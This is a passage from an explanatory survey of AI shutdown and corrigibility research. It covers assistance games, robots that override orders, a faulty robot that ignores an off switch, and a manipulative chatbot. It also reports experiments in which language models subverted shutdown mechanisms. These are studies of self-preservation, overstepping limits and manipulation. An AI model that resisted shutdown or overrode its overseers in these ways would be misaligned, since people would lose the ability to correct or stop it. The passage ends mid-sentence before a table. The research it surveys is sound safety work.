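These worst cases may not be typical. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that small, deliberately chosen biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they identified assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. One of these assumptions is that a single reward function fits the data best, which Skalse and Abate object is false in most real cases. They accept that prior knowledge about what people want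 could exclude many of the bad estimates, as long as it did not also exclude the true reward. For example, Rob could reasonably rule out that a hotel stay involves a gain of 960 and a loss of 1,000.

Two papers from 2026 study humans who differ from the one in the supervision game. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, considers a person who is still finding out what she likes, such as someone trying different kinds of films. If an observer knows only that her choices become nearly optimal on average, it can learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values the others. The observer can learn the best option by assuming that she wants whatever she chose last time, which is close to plain obedience. It can also learn the relative values if it knows that her errors follow the noisily rational formula.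 The extra knowledge that would justify overriding her therefore comes largely from an assumption about how she errs.

In the other paper, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), Biechy, Li and colleagues consider a person who misperceives results. Suppose Alice enjoys half of her stays at a hotel but remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. She will choose hotels exactly as an unbiased person would if 70% of the stays were good. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only her choices can do no better than guess between these two cases.

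They also show that an observer can detect some biases by intervening. If a person discounts bad results more heavily the surer she is of her opinion, the observer can arrange a series of failures and see whether she keeps going after an unbiased person would have tried something else. This does not work for every bias, and it would be hard to defend an assistant that deliberately booked bad hotels to test its user.

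### Better tracking or a loss of control

A robot that has correctly learned Alice's preferences always books the hotel she prefers, while an obedient one does so 73% of the time. By Nozick's conditionals, the first robot tracks her preference better, because its booking would be different if she had preferred the other hotel all along. It also responds to her preference, which is more distal than her order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives the example of a robot that refuses to fetch its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. If he wants to stay sober, the refusal serves his distal reason but not his proximal one. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes such refusals as cooperation in which the machine overrides a command for the person's long-term well-being.

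But tracking also requires the robot to respond when Alice's reasons change, and the learning robot does this badly. Suppose she comes to prefer the central hotel after 20 trips on which she preferred the quiet one. Because θ is fixed in the model, Rob treats her new orders as mistakes. It would take about 20 more trips for the evidence for the central hotel to balance the evidence for the quiet one. An obedient robot would respond on the next trip, as long as she gave the right order. A designer could let θ change in the model, but then old orders would count for less and Rob would have less basis for overriding new ones.

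Alice also loses a way to correct the robot. If Rob refuses an order, she cannot tell whether it has noticed her mistake or is missing a feature. Repeating the order may not help, because in the supervision game Rob treats the repeat as only more noisy evidence. In the example where the odds were 7.4 to 1 for the quiet hotel, a second order for the central one would lower them to 2.7 to 1, and Rob would still book the quiet one.

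A robot can therefore track a person's reasons better by overriding her order, if its model is right and her preferences are stable. She still loses control, because she can no longer make the robot do what she decides, and whether she benefits depends on a model she may have no way to check. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will shut down whenever an attentive human would want it to if four conditions hold: the robot knows what she wants, it knows everything she has observed, it is able to shut itself down, and she never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and few real robots would meet them.

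As one remedy, *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* calls for a chain of command through which the user can override the machine's objection. The robot in the supervision game would treat the override as another noisy order, so obeying it has to be a separate rule or a goal in its own right. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cared about respecting human preferences would not be indifferent to evading an order that expressed them. Milli and colleagues' reward has no term for disobedience itself, so disobeying matters only through its results.

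In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi goes further and ranks deference above everything else the agent pursues, including its task, so no expected benefit can outweigh it. Deference then no longer depends on how much the agent has left to learn, but the agent also carries out orders it correctly believes to be mistakes. In the hotel example, Alice would lose 0.54 per trip this way if Rob's model were right. If Rob had no feature for her employer's limit, deference would stop Rob from booking her a room she could not claim for.

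## A robot with a mistake in its reward function

When Rob has no feature for the refund limit, Alice's orders look like mistakes and Rob overrides them. A robot with the right list of features can also override orders if a programmer made an error in the formula that turns the features into a reward. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studied whether an off switch would protect people from a robot with such an error.

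### A plus sign in place of a minus

Carey's robot chooses between two paths. The safe path is worth 1 to the human. The risky path is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows θ. She orders one of the paths, and the robot then decides for itself which to take, as in the supervision game. The robot assumes that at least 99% of her orders are the best ones and that the rest are random.

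In 90% of cases the robot has the right formula. In the other 10% it has a sign error and computes 2 + 52θ, and it does not know that its formula might be wrong. It calculates that the risky path is worth 2 or 54, both more than the safe path, so it takes the risky path whatever the human orders. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ = 1, so she loses 50. These cases contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value of the game. She can never get more than 2 in the remaining cases, so the expected value is negative however she gives her orders, and the best she can achieve is −1.05.

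Carey then adds an off switch partway along the risky path, where the human can order the robot to shut down for a value of 0. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects a value of at least 2 from continuing. The switch therefore does not prevent the loss of 50, and the best expected value is still −1.05.

### Why evidence does not help

The faulty robot has the correct prior over θ and is not overconfident. The two values it considers possible for the risky path are 52 apart, as they are under the right formula. But a robot has a positive incentive to defer only if it thinks the act might be bad. With the right formula, the expected gain from the risky path is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 50 = 25, so Δ is 1 if the human is rational. With the wrong formula, the expected gain is 28 and the expected loss is zero, so Δ is zero with a rational human and slightly negative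 with one who occasionally gives a random order.

The human's orders do not correct the robot either. If she orders the safe path, a robot with the right formula becomes almost certain that θ is 1. The faulty robot thinks the order is a mistake whether θ is 0 or 1, so its probability for θ = 1 stays at one half. It learns just as little from an order to shut down. If it learned from another source that θ was 1, it would value the risky path at 54 instead of 28 and have even more reason to continue.

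In the hotel example, θ might be 1 if Alice cannot climb stairs, and the risky option might be a top-floor room in a building without a lift. With the sign error, Rob counts her inability to climb stairs in favour of the room. Rob would book the room for anyone, and would expect it to be best for the guests least able to use it.

The faulty robot tracks the wrong property but does well in many cases, like the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves. Whenever θ is 0, both formulas give 2 and the robot behaves perfectly, so a designer who tested only such cases would find nothing wrong. The robot's fault is harder to correct than the classifier's. Training on more varied photographs could have stopped the classifier from relying on snow, but Carey's robot treats its formula as fixed and uses evidence only to estimate θ.

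### Hard-coded shutdown

Carey compares this robot with one that is hard-coded to shut down whenever ordered to and otherwise decides as before. Suppose the human always orders the safe path first, and then orders shutdown if the robot reaches the switch. A working robot takes the safe path, which gives her 1. A faulty robot starts along the risky path and shuts down, which gives her 0. Her expected value rises to 0.9.

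This is only an example of a policy that works. The human can do better by using what she knows about θ, so that she orders the risky path and lets the robot finish when θ is 0:

| Robot | θ | Probability | Robot decides whether to shut down | Hard-coded, same orders every time | Hard-coded, orders depend on θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | 45% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Working | 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
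| Faulty | 0 | 5% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | −1.05 | 0.9 | 1.45 |

The protection fails if the robot can choose a course of action in which the switch is unavailable. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent has a reason to make a human override less likely if it regards its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in the override. This describes the faulty robot, which interprets a shutdown order as a random mistake.

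Carey also tries the two kinds of reward for shutting down that Soares and colleagues examined. With a large fixed reward, working robots shut down too, and the human gets nothing. With a reward equal to what the robot would expect from continuing, the robot still avoids the switch if it gains even slightly from doing so, for instance because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

### What a switch is for

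None of this contradicts the theorems about the off-switch game and the supervision game, which assume that the robot has the beliefs about θ that correct reasoning would produce. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave replies to Carey that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and doubts that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ever believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

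Carey answers that a shutdown button exists for occasions when all other assurances have failed. A button that works only if the prior and the reward function contain no critical errors is of little use then. Uncertainty could replace the button only if the robot were uncertain about everything that might matter. Exact reasoning about every possible world and set of values is computationally intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which would also have to be free of serious errors.

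This is a good argument for a separate safeguard, and Gleave partly accepts it. If a robot is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate may not change its belief, because it can attribute the request to a bias against admitting such plain tastes. Gleave thinks practical systems need both the helpfulness of assistance games and some protection against a wrong model, but knows of no good theory that combines them.

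Designers could try to detect errors before giving the robot any autonomy, as Milli and colleagues do with their trial period. But a test that relies on the robot's own model can miss a fault in that model. Carey imagines a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. During the trial the human always orders the better action, and the robot appears to predict every order correctly. When it starts to choose for itself, it always performs the worse one. Rob might record refundable and non-refundable bookings as the same thing, pass the trial while Alice orders refundable rooms, and then book only non-refundable ones. If the better action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

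Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, even if its reward function, its prior or its list of actions is wrong. Carey thought it feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game, but did not do so.

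### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Tom Everitt define what a robot and a human must do between them for shutdown to protect her. In their model, the robot acts, the human can ask it to shut down, and the robot acts again. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it also covers machines that do not maximise expected utility. A robot is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

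- Obedience: if she asks for shutdown, the robot and any other agents it has created shut down. This must hold even in situations where she would not actually have asked.
- Vigilance: the robot ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she could expect to do better with it off.
- Caution: shutting the robot down has an expected utility of at least zero for her, where zero is a neutral level. Without this condition, a robot could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would leave it running.

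These conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least zero. Whenever she could expect to do better with the robot off, she tells it to shut down and it does. Otherwise, leaving it on is at least as good for her as shutting it down. She therefore does at least as well as if it always shut down, which by the caution condition is worth at least zero. The argument does not depend on the robot's reward function, so it holds even if that function has a sign error. Carey's hard-coded robot meets the conditions as long as the human orders shutdown whenever it reaches the switch and θ is 1.

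Carey and Everitt also prove a result close to a test of tracking. They call a robot non-obstructive if the human would still do at least as well with it as if it shut down, even after her preferences changed and her requests changed with them. A robot is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that does not make her less vigilant.

A chatbot in their paper fails this test even though it always shuts down when its user would want it to. It manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then does the opposite of what she asks. If she came to care only about being obeyed, its behaviour would be worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0. The chatbot acts on the preference it has inferred but has taken away her ability to change its behaviour.

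A shutdown-instructable robot responds directly to the command, and the human's vigilance connects the command to her reasons. If she stops paying attention, the robot may still obey every request, but its behaviour no longer depends on her reasons in the right way. The guarantee therefore requires constant supervision. The guarantee also permits manipulation about matters other than shutdown, as long as the robot also does enough good. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power.

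The definition is also hard to implement because vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. A program that enforced them directly would need that function, and could then maximise it instead. Carey and Everitt suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, tools that detect lying, and penalties for large or irreversible effects. It is an open question whether these come close enough to the definition to ensure safety.

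### Rewards in strict order

To rank deference above the task, Nayebi (2025) gives the robot five reward functions, in order of priority:

1. Deference: it gets 1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: it loses reward if it changes the probability that the switch works.
3. Truthfulness: it gets 1 if everything it tells her is true and −1 otherwise.
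4. Low impact: it loses reward for changing how easily a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task: it gets a reward between −B and B.

The robot maximises a weighted sum of the five, with weights α₁ to α₅. If it waits, it gets at least α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and does the task as badly as possible. If it acts without asking or switches itself off, it gets at most −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. Waiting is therefore always better if

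2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The proof depends only on B, the limit on the task reward, and not on what the reward is for. In Carey's scenario, the sign error changes the value of the risky path from −50 to 54, so a B of 54 covers both formulas. For example, with α₁ = 240, α₃ = 120, α₄ = 110 and α₅ = 1, the left side is 480 and the right side is 458. The robot would wait for the human's decision even with the wrong formula, and she could stop it.

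The robot waits no matter how poor the human's judgement is, so deference does not guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, the act is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The robot waits and tells the truth, but the human still ends up with −2. To prove that the human benefits, Nayebi has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do.

The design also needs the higher-ranked rewards to be nearly right. Nayebi proves that small errors in the combined reward and in the robot's planning cause at most a proportionately small probability of failure. But a sign error in the deference reward would be large and would make the robot avoid waiting. The design is still an improvement, because it is easier to check whether a robot waited than whether a formula captures everything a person wants.

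The guarantee is harder to extend to many rounds, because breaking a rule now might bring more reward later. If the robot values each round at least half as much as the one before, all the later rounds in a long game can together matter as much as the present one. A larger α₁ does not solve this, because it also raises the rewards at stake in later rounds. In that case, Nayebi's proof requires a cap on rewards. Any robot that plans far ahead would need this cap, because it has to give later rounds nearly as much weight as the present one.

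*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a stricter ranking, in which no finite gain on the task can outweigh a shutdown instruction. If the human says "shut down", the robot treats it as settled that she prefers shutdown. Writing an instruction does not by itself give a language model this ranking. In an experiment the paper describes, models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over the user's messages.

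Both ranked designs respond to the command whatever the reason for it. The human's other reasons can affect the robot only through the task reward, which has the lowest priority and may be wrong. If the task reward had the sign error about stairs, Rob would propose the top-floor room, Alice would refuse it, and Rob would obey. But Rob would still count her difficulty with stairs in the room's favour and might propose a similar room for her next trip.

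## An assistant that may misread the human's answer

Carey's robot ignored its human because its reward function contained an error, but a robot without such an error may also decide not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare waiting for the human's decision to receiving free information, which never makes a rational agent worse off on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth argues that some rational agents would avoid free information. He adds that even a robot that wants to hear the human's answer may not trust that answer enough to be bound by it.

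### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof that free information is worth having. Frank Ramsey had found a similar argument in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Suppose an agent has to choose an action f from a fixed set. It can choose now, or it can first learn which of several possible pieces of evidence E is true. Good proved that

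Σ p(E) × max EU(f | E) ≥ max EU(f)

where EU stands for expected utility, the sum covers every E the agent might learn, and each maximum covers every action in the set. The left side is the value of learning first and the right side is the value of choosing now. They are equal only if some action is best whatever the agent learns.

The earlier example in which Rob might see Alice looking through cheap hotels shows why this holds:

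| | She browses cheap hotels (30%) | She does not (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | −10 | 11.4 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Rob chooses now, it gets the higher of the two averages, 5. If it looks first, it can choose the better action in each column, which is worth 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 11.4 ≈ 8. As *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) puts it, the average of the maximums is always at least as high as the maximum of the averages.

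The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility and has a precise probability for every possibility.
- It is certain that it will update by conditionalization and then choose the best action by its new beliefs.
- The information is free, so getting it changes neither the available actions nor their utilities.

### Agents that refuse free information

An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can violate the first assumption. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, such an agent values a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might square the probability, so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

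Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, apply this rule to a choice between two lotteries with 100 tickets. The safe lottery pays $1,000 on every ticket. The risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If each dollar has a utility of 1, the risky lottery is worth 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 ≈ 990, so the cautious agent prefers the safe one.

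Suppose the agent can find out whether its ticket is between 1 and 11 before it chooses. If it is, the risky lottery offers a 10/11 chance of $2,000, which is worth about 1,653, so the agent would switch to that lottery. If it is not, both lotteries pay $1,000. Finding out therefore leads to the same payments as choosing the risky lottery, which the agent values at 990 beforehand, so it would rather not find out.

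An agent without precise probabilities can also avoid information. Bradley and Steele imagine two urns of ten marbles each, with ten black and ten white marbles distributed between them in an unknown way. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before the toss, the probability of black is one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest possible expected value would then refuse the bet and get nothing. It would therefore pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning the urn.

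Bradley and Steele respond by recommending a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every probability the agent considers possible. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows the agent to do so. This result makes imprecise probabilities easier to defend as rational, but the rule would not guarantee that a robot listened to the human.

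Even an agent that maximises expected utility with precise probabilities may refuse information if it doubts that it will update correctly. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives the example of Ann, who can bet on the second of two tosses of a fair coin. A bet on either heads or tails wins $1 if correct and loses $2 if not, so its expected loss is $0.50 and she prefers not to bet. She can see the first toss before deciding, but thinks she might then commit the gambler's fallacy. After seeing heads, for example, she might become 90% confident of tails and bet on it. If the probability of this error is 10%, seeing the first toss costs her an average of 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05, and it cannot help her because the tosses are independent. It is therefore rational for her not to look, even if she would in fact have reasoned correctly.

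Neth proves that the problem is general. If an agent gives any positive probability to failing to conditionalize, and its errors are unrelated to which action is best, then there is some choice in which it does better without free information. An advanced robot would have good reason to doubt that it will conditionalize, because exact conditionalization is computationally intractable and any physical machine can malfunction.

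The theorem shows only that such choices exist, and deferring to Alice need not be one of them. In the hotel example where Rob's belief ranged from −40 to 60, booking at once was worth 10 and following her answer was worth 18. Suppose Rob might sometimes reverse her answer, booking after a refusal and cancelling after an approval. It would still prefer hearing her answer to booking at once, unless it expected to reverse the answer more than 31% of the time.

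Neth notes that aversion to information also matters only if Rob hears the answer and then decides what to do. If Alice's decision takes effect automatically and is always right, waiting gives Rob the value of the booking when it is good for her and zero when it is bad. No other option does better in either case, so Rob would have no reason to bypass her even if it cared only about the worst case, had no precise probabilities or expected to misinterpret her. The argument is therefore weaker against a physical switch than against an assistant that has to interpret a reply in ordinary language.

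### When the answer may be wrong

Neth's other argument applies even if Rob meets all of Good's conditions. Rob might mishear "yes" as "no". Alice might lie, perhaps for strategic reasons, or deceive herself about what she wants. Engineers could improve a bad microphone, but self-deception is harder to fix. They could also try to build a robot that ignored the possibility of misleading answers, but Neth points out that it would be bad at tasks that require an accurate model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

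Neth returns to the Rob that is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel, with a belief spread evenly from −10 to 90. With probability ε, the answer Rob receives is the opposite of the right one. The value of deferring then has two parts:

1. With probability 0.9 the booking is good for her, with an average value of 45. It goes ahead if the answer is right, which contributes 0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) = 40.5 − 40.5ε.
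2. With probability 0.1 the booking is bad for her, with an average value of −5. It goes ahead if the answer is wrong, which contributes 0.1 × (−5) × ε = −0.5ε.

Deferring is therefore worth 40.5 − 41ε. Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

The same calculation works for other beliefs. If G is the expected gain from good bookings and L the expected loss from bad ones, as in the proof for a rational human, deferring is worth G(1 − ε) − Lε and booking at once is worth G − L. As long as G is greater than L, Rob has a positive incentive to defer only if

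ε < L / (G + L)

| Rob's belief about the booking | G | L | Rob stops deferring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

A sufficiently confident Rob will book without asking whenever Alice's error rate is above zero, so objecting that her answers are wrong less than 1% of the time does not help much.

### Hearing a refusal and booking anyway

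This result does not contradict Good's theorem, because a Rob that defers not only gathers information but also gives up the option of booking if Alice refuses. If Rob could listen to Alice and then choose freely, listening would never be worse than booking at once.

With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68, while listening and then choosing is worth 40. Rob gets the same 40 as if it had never asked, because it books whatever it hears:

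| What Rob does | Probability that she dislikes the hotel, after a refusal | Action after a refusal | Expected utility at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books at once | Rob never hears the refusal | Books | 40 |
| Listens, then chooses | 84% | Books | 40 |
| Defers | 84% | Does not book | 39.68 |

A refusal raises Rob's probability that Alice dislikes the hotel from 10% to 84%. Rob still books because it estimates that she would gain 45 on average if she liked the hotel and lose only 5 if she did not. The expected utility of booking after a refusal is 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8.

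Here Rob can have either receptivity or reactivity without the other. The Rob that listens is highly receptive, since it concludes that Alice probably has a reason to refuse, but her refusal does not affect what it does. A Rob that defers acts on her answer and would do so even if it learned nothing from it. A test that only checked whether an assistant understood a refusal would not distinguish the two.

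Rob may still react to stronger evidence. If Alice refused twice and the errors were independent, as they might be with a bad microphone, Rob would become almost certain that she disliked the hotel and would cancel. Asking twice and cancelling only after two refusals would be worth 40.46, so Rob would again have a reason to ask. But a second question would not help if Alice was deceiving herself, because she would probably give the same wrong answer both times.

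### Whether Rob is right to ignore her

One could object that Rob should not defer to an answer it has good reason to distrust. Milli and colleagues made a similar point about robots that override mistaken orders. Neth accepts that Rob acts rationally given its own beliefs, and that its reasoning also looks acceptable from outside if its prior is reasonable. If the prior is strange, however, the same reasoning can lead to terrible decisions. The off-switch game was attractive because designers cannot write down a reward function that captures everything people want, and it seemed they would not need to, since the robot would defer to people anyway. But if deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard.

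The designers' task may be somewhat easier. At an error rate of 2%, Rob defers as long as L is more than about 1/49 of G, so the prior can be wrong in some details if it doesn't greatly understate the possible loss. But this would have to be true for every action the robot might consider, including ones the designers had not thought of.

The hotel example shows how much can depend on it. Suppose Rob's prior is backwards, and the booking is really equally likely to be worth anything from −90 to 10. The error rate is still 2%:

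| | Prior is right | Prior is backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 40 | −40 |
| Always defer | 39.68 | −0.32 |

Deferring loses 0.32 if the prior is right and saves 39.68 if it is backwards. A designer who thinks the prior has more than a 0.8% chance of being backwards should make Rob defer. Rob would reach the same conclusion if its beliefs allowed for this possibility, but the designer cannot count on that. This is a strong argument for requiring deference even when the robot's calculation favours acting alone.

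Neth also considers a higher-stakes case from Russell's book. A robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. It is quite confident that the plan is right and not certain that asking would reveal what people really want, so it goes ahead without asking.

Whether the robot would do this depends on how bad it thinks an orange sky could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 99% chance that the plan would be worth 100 and a 1% chance that people would hate the new sky so much that the plan would be worth −1,000. Then G is 99 and L is 10, so the robot asks unless it expects more than 9% of answers to be wrong. If it thought the bad outcome would be worth only −10, L would be 0.1 and it would stop asking at an error rate of about 0.1%. High stakes alone do not protect people, because multiplying every value by the same number leaves the threshold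 unchanged. (With a noisily rational human, by contrast, errors become rarer as the stakes rise.)

### How often robots would fail to defer

Neth argues that a robot's failures to defer could be a problem even if they were rare, because a single failure could involve an irreversible action, such as using up a resource or permanently changing people's preferences. He also sees no good reason to think failures would be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

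*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which cites Neth's paper, is more sceptical that an agent that resists shutdown in some situations would also resist it when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Many goals would be much harder to achieve after such a catastrophe, so an agent with those goals would have a reason to avoid it. This applies especially to Rob, whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences. Rob would not carry out a plan that it expected to be a disaster for people. But Neth's argument concerns a robot that wrongly believes its plan is good, so its concern for people would not stop it.

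The same paper discusses the experiment mentioned earlier, in which language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs that included no instruction to comply. The resistance disappeared when DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and also when the team explained that the models were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. The results suggest that some apparent disobedience comes from unclear instructions, which people can fix. They do not show what a model would do if it understood a refusal and thought the person was mistaken.

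### Strong and weak assumptions

Neth concludes with a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI will be safe. If the proof assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, is certain to conditionalize and has perfect access to human preferences, it may not apply to real machines. If it assumes much less, it covers more machines but can no longer guarantee that they will defer. Neth allows that some set of assumptions might be realistic and still strong enough to be useful, but thinks we know too little about future AI to say whether anyone will find one.

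The dilemma is less severe for the off-switch game than this suggests, because the three assumptions are not equally important. If the switch is automatic and Rob knows that the answers are right, the proof needs neither expected utility nor conditionalization. Perfect access matters most, but even that assumption can be relaxed, since a Rob that maximises expected utility defers whenever ε is below L/(G + L). However, this guarantees deference only if someone can show that Rob's estimate of L will stay high enough. A robot that has learned a great deal, or thinks it has, will often have a very small L. Neth is therefore right that uncertainty about human preferences cannot guarantee deference by itself.

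Designers could instead make deference independent of what the robot expects to learn. Nayebi does this by ranking the reward for waiting above all others. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories, or courses of events, of the same length. Such an agent might prefer one way of spending the next hour to another but have no preference between being shut down after an hour and after a day. Both proposals replace assumptions about the robot's beliefs with assumptions about which preferences designers can train into it. Neither solves the problem of misheard answers, because even a perfectly deferential Rob will book the hotel if he mistakes Alice's refusal for approval.

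## A robot that knows things the human does not

In the hotel examples, Alice knew whether a booking was good for her, so a wrong answer could come only from her mistake or Rob's misunderstanding. But a rational person whose answer is understood correctly can still choose wrongly if the robot has facts that she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which each player may see only part of the situation. The researchers expect such differences in information with powerful AI systems, which may have more sensors than the people in charge of them and process information faster.

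### What each player sees

The game has one round:

1. Chance picks the state of the world, using probabilities that both players know.
2. The human and the robot each receive an observation, which may reveal part of the state.
3. They play the off-switch game as before, with the robot moving first.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the act goes ahead.

A policy assigns a move to each observation, and a pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected payoff. Each player knows the other's policy and can draw conclusions from it. The human is rational and asking her doesn't reduce the payoff, so if the robot acts without asking her, the reason can't be human error or the burden of answering.

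### Deleting files

In the paper's first example, a user asks a robot to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The robot writes a script that works on only one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. A legacy script is for version 1.0 and a modern one is for version 2.0. A modern script crashes a computer running version 1.0, while a legacy script does little harm on version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

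| Version | Script | Value of running it | Runs if the robot always waits | Runs if the robot waits only with modern scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Legacy | 3 | No | Yes |
| 1.0 | Modern | −5 | No | No |
| 2.0 | Legacy | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0 | Modern | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Expected payoff | | | 1 | 1.75 |

Waiting every time is not the best policy, for the following reasons:

1. If the robot always waits, the user learns nothing about the script from being asked. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves.
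2. Suppose the robot has a legacy script. She will refuse it if it is worth 3 and approve it if it is worth −1, so waiting is worth (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. Running it at once is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Δ is therefore −1.5.
3. Suppose the robot has a modern script. Waiting is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, while running it at once and switching off are both worth 0, so Δ is 2.5.
4. The robot therefore runs legacy scripts at once and waits with modern ones. The user can now infer that any script she is asked about is modern. Her answers stay the same, and they are now always right.

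No other pair of policies does better than 1.75. In the original game, a rational human always chose the option that was really better, but here she chooses the one that is better as far as she can tell. For legacy scripts, the covariance between her answer and the script's value is negative, even though her reasoning is faultless.

### When the robot can still always wait

The robot's observation is redundant if it gives no information about the state beyond what the human's observation gives. Garber and colleagues prove that in this case some optimal pair of policies has the robot always wait. The human knew everything in the original game, but here she can lack information as long as the robot has nothing useful to add. Similarly, if her observation is redundant, some optimal pair has the robot never wait.

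If the robot can tell the user which kind of script it has written, it can always wait, and she will approve exactly the two good combinations. The expected payoff rises to 2. In general, deference is again optimal if the robot has a different message for each observation it might make.

But if she can tell the robot her version, the robot can make the decision alone, and the payoff is also 2. So when both can report everything, the model gives no reason to prefer human control, and a designer who wants it has to choose it on other grounds.

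### More information can mean less deference

Between these extremes, giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff of an optimal pair. One set of observations is more informative than another here if adding noise to each player's observation separately, possibly using a random signal that both share, would turn the first set into the second. Extra messages cannot lower the payoff either, because the players can ignore them.

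The effect on deference is less predictable. In a second example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the robot has script A or script B. All six combinations are equally likely:

| Version | Value of running script A | Value of running script B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, she refuses when that digit is 1 and approves when it is 2. The robot does best by always waiting, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

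If she can see the full version number, she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on the other two. These answers are right for script B but wrong for script A on both 1.0 and 1.1. The robot therefore runs script A at once and waits only with script B, so it asks her less often than before even though she knows more. This raises the payoff to 1.33, whereas always waiting would give 1.17.

Garber and colleagues explain this by looking at the combinations in which the act goes ahead. The best the two players can do in this example is to run the script in every case except the one worth −5. They could not do this when she saw only the first digit, because she could not tell 1.0 from 1.1. New information lets the players choose new sets of cases in which to act, and the best of these may require the robot to wait more or less often.

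Taking information away from the robot can also make it wait less often. In another example, a robot offers to fix a programmer's bugs. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits unless there are many. If it cannot tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

### A channel with too few messages

One might expect the robot to wait more often if it could at least tell the human part of what it knows. A longer version of the paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), contains an example in which the opposite happens. The robot sees one of three facts and the human sees one of four. In a simplified version with 12 equally likely combinations, the act has these values:

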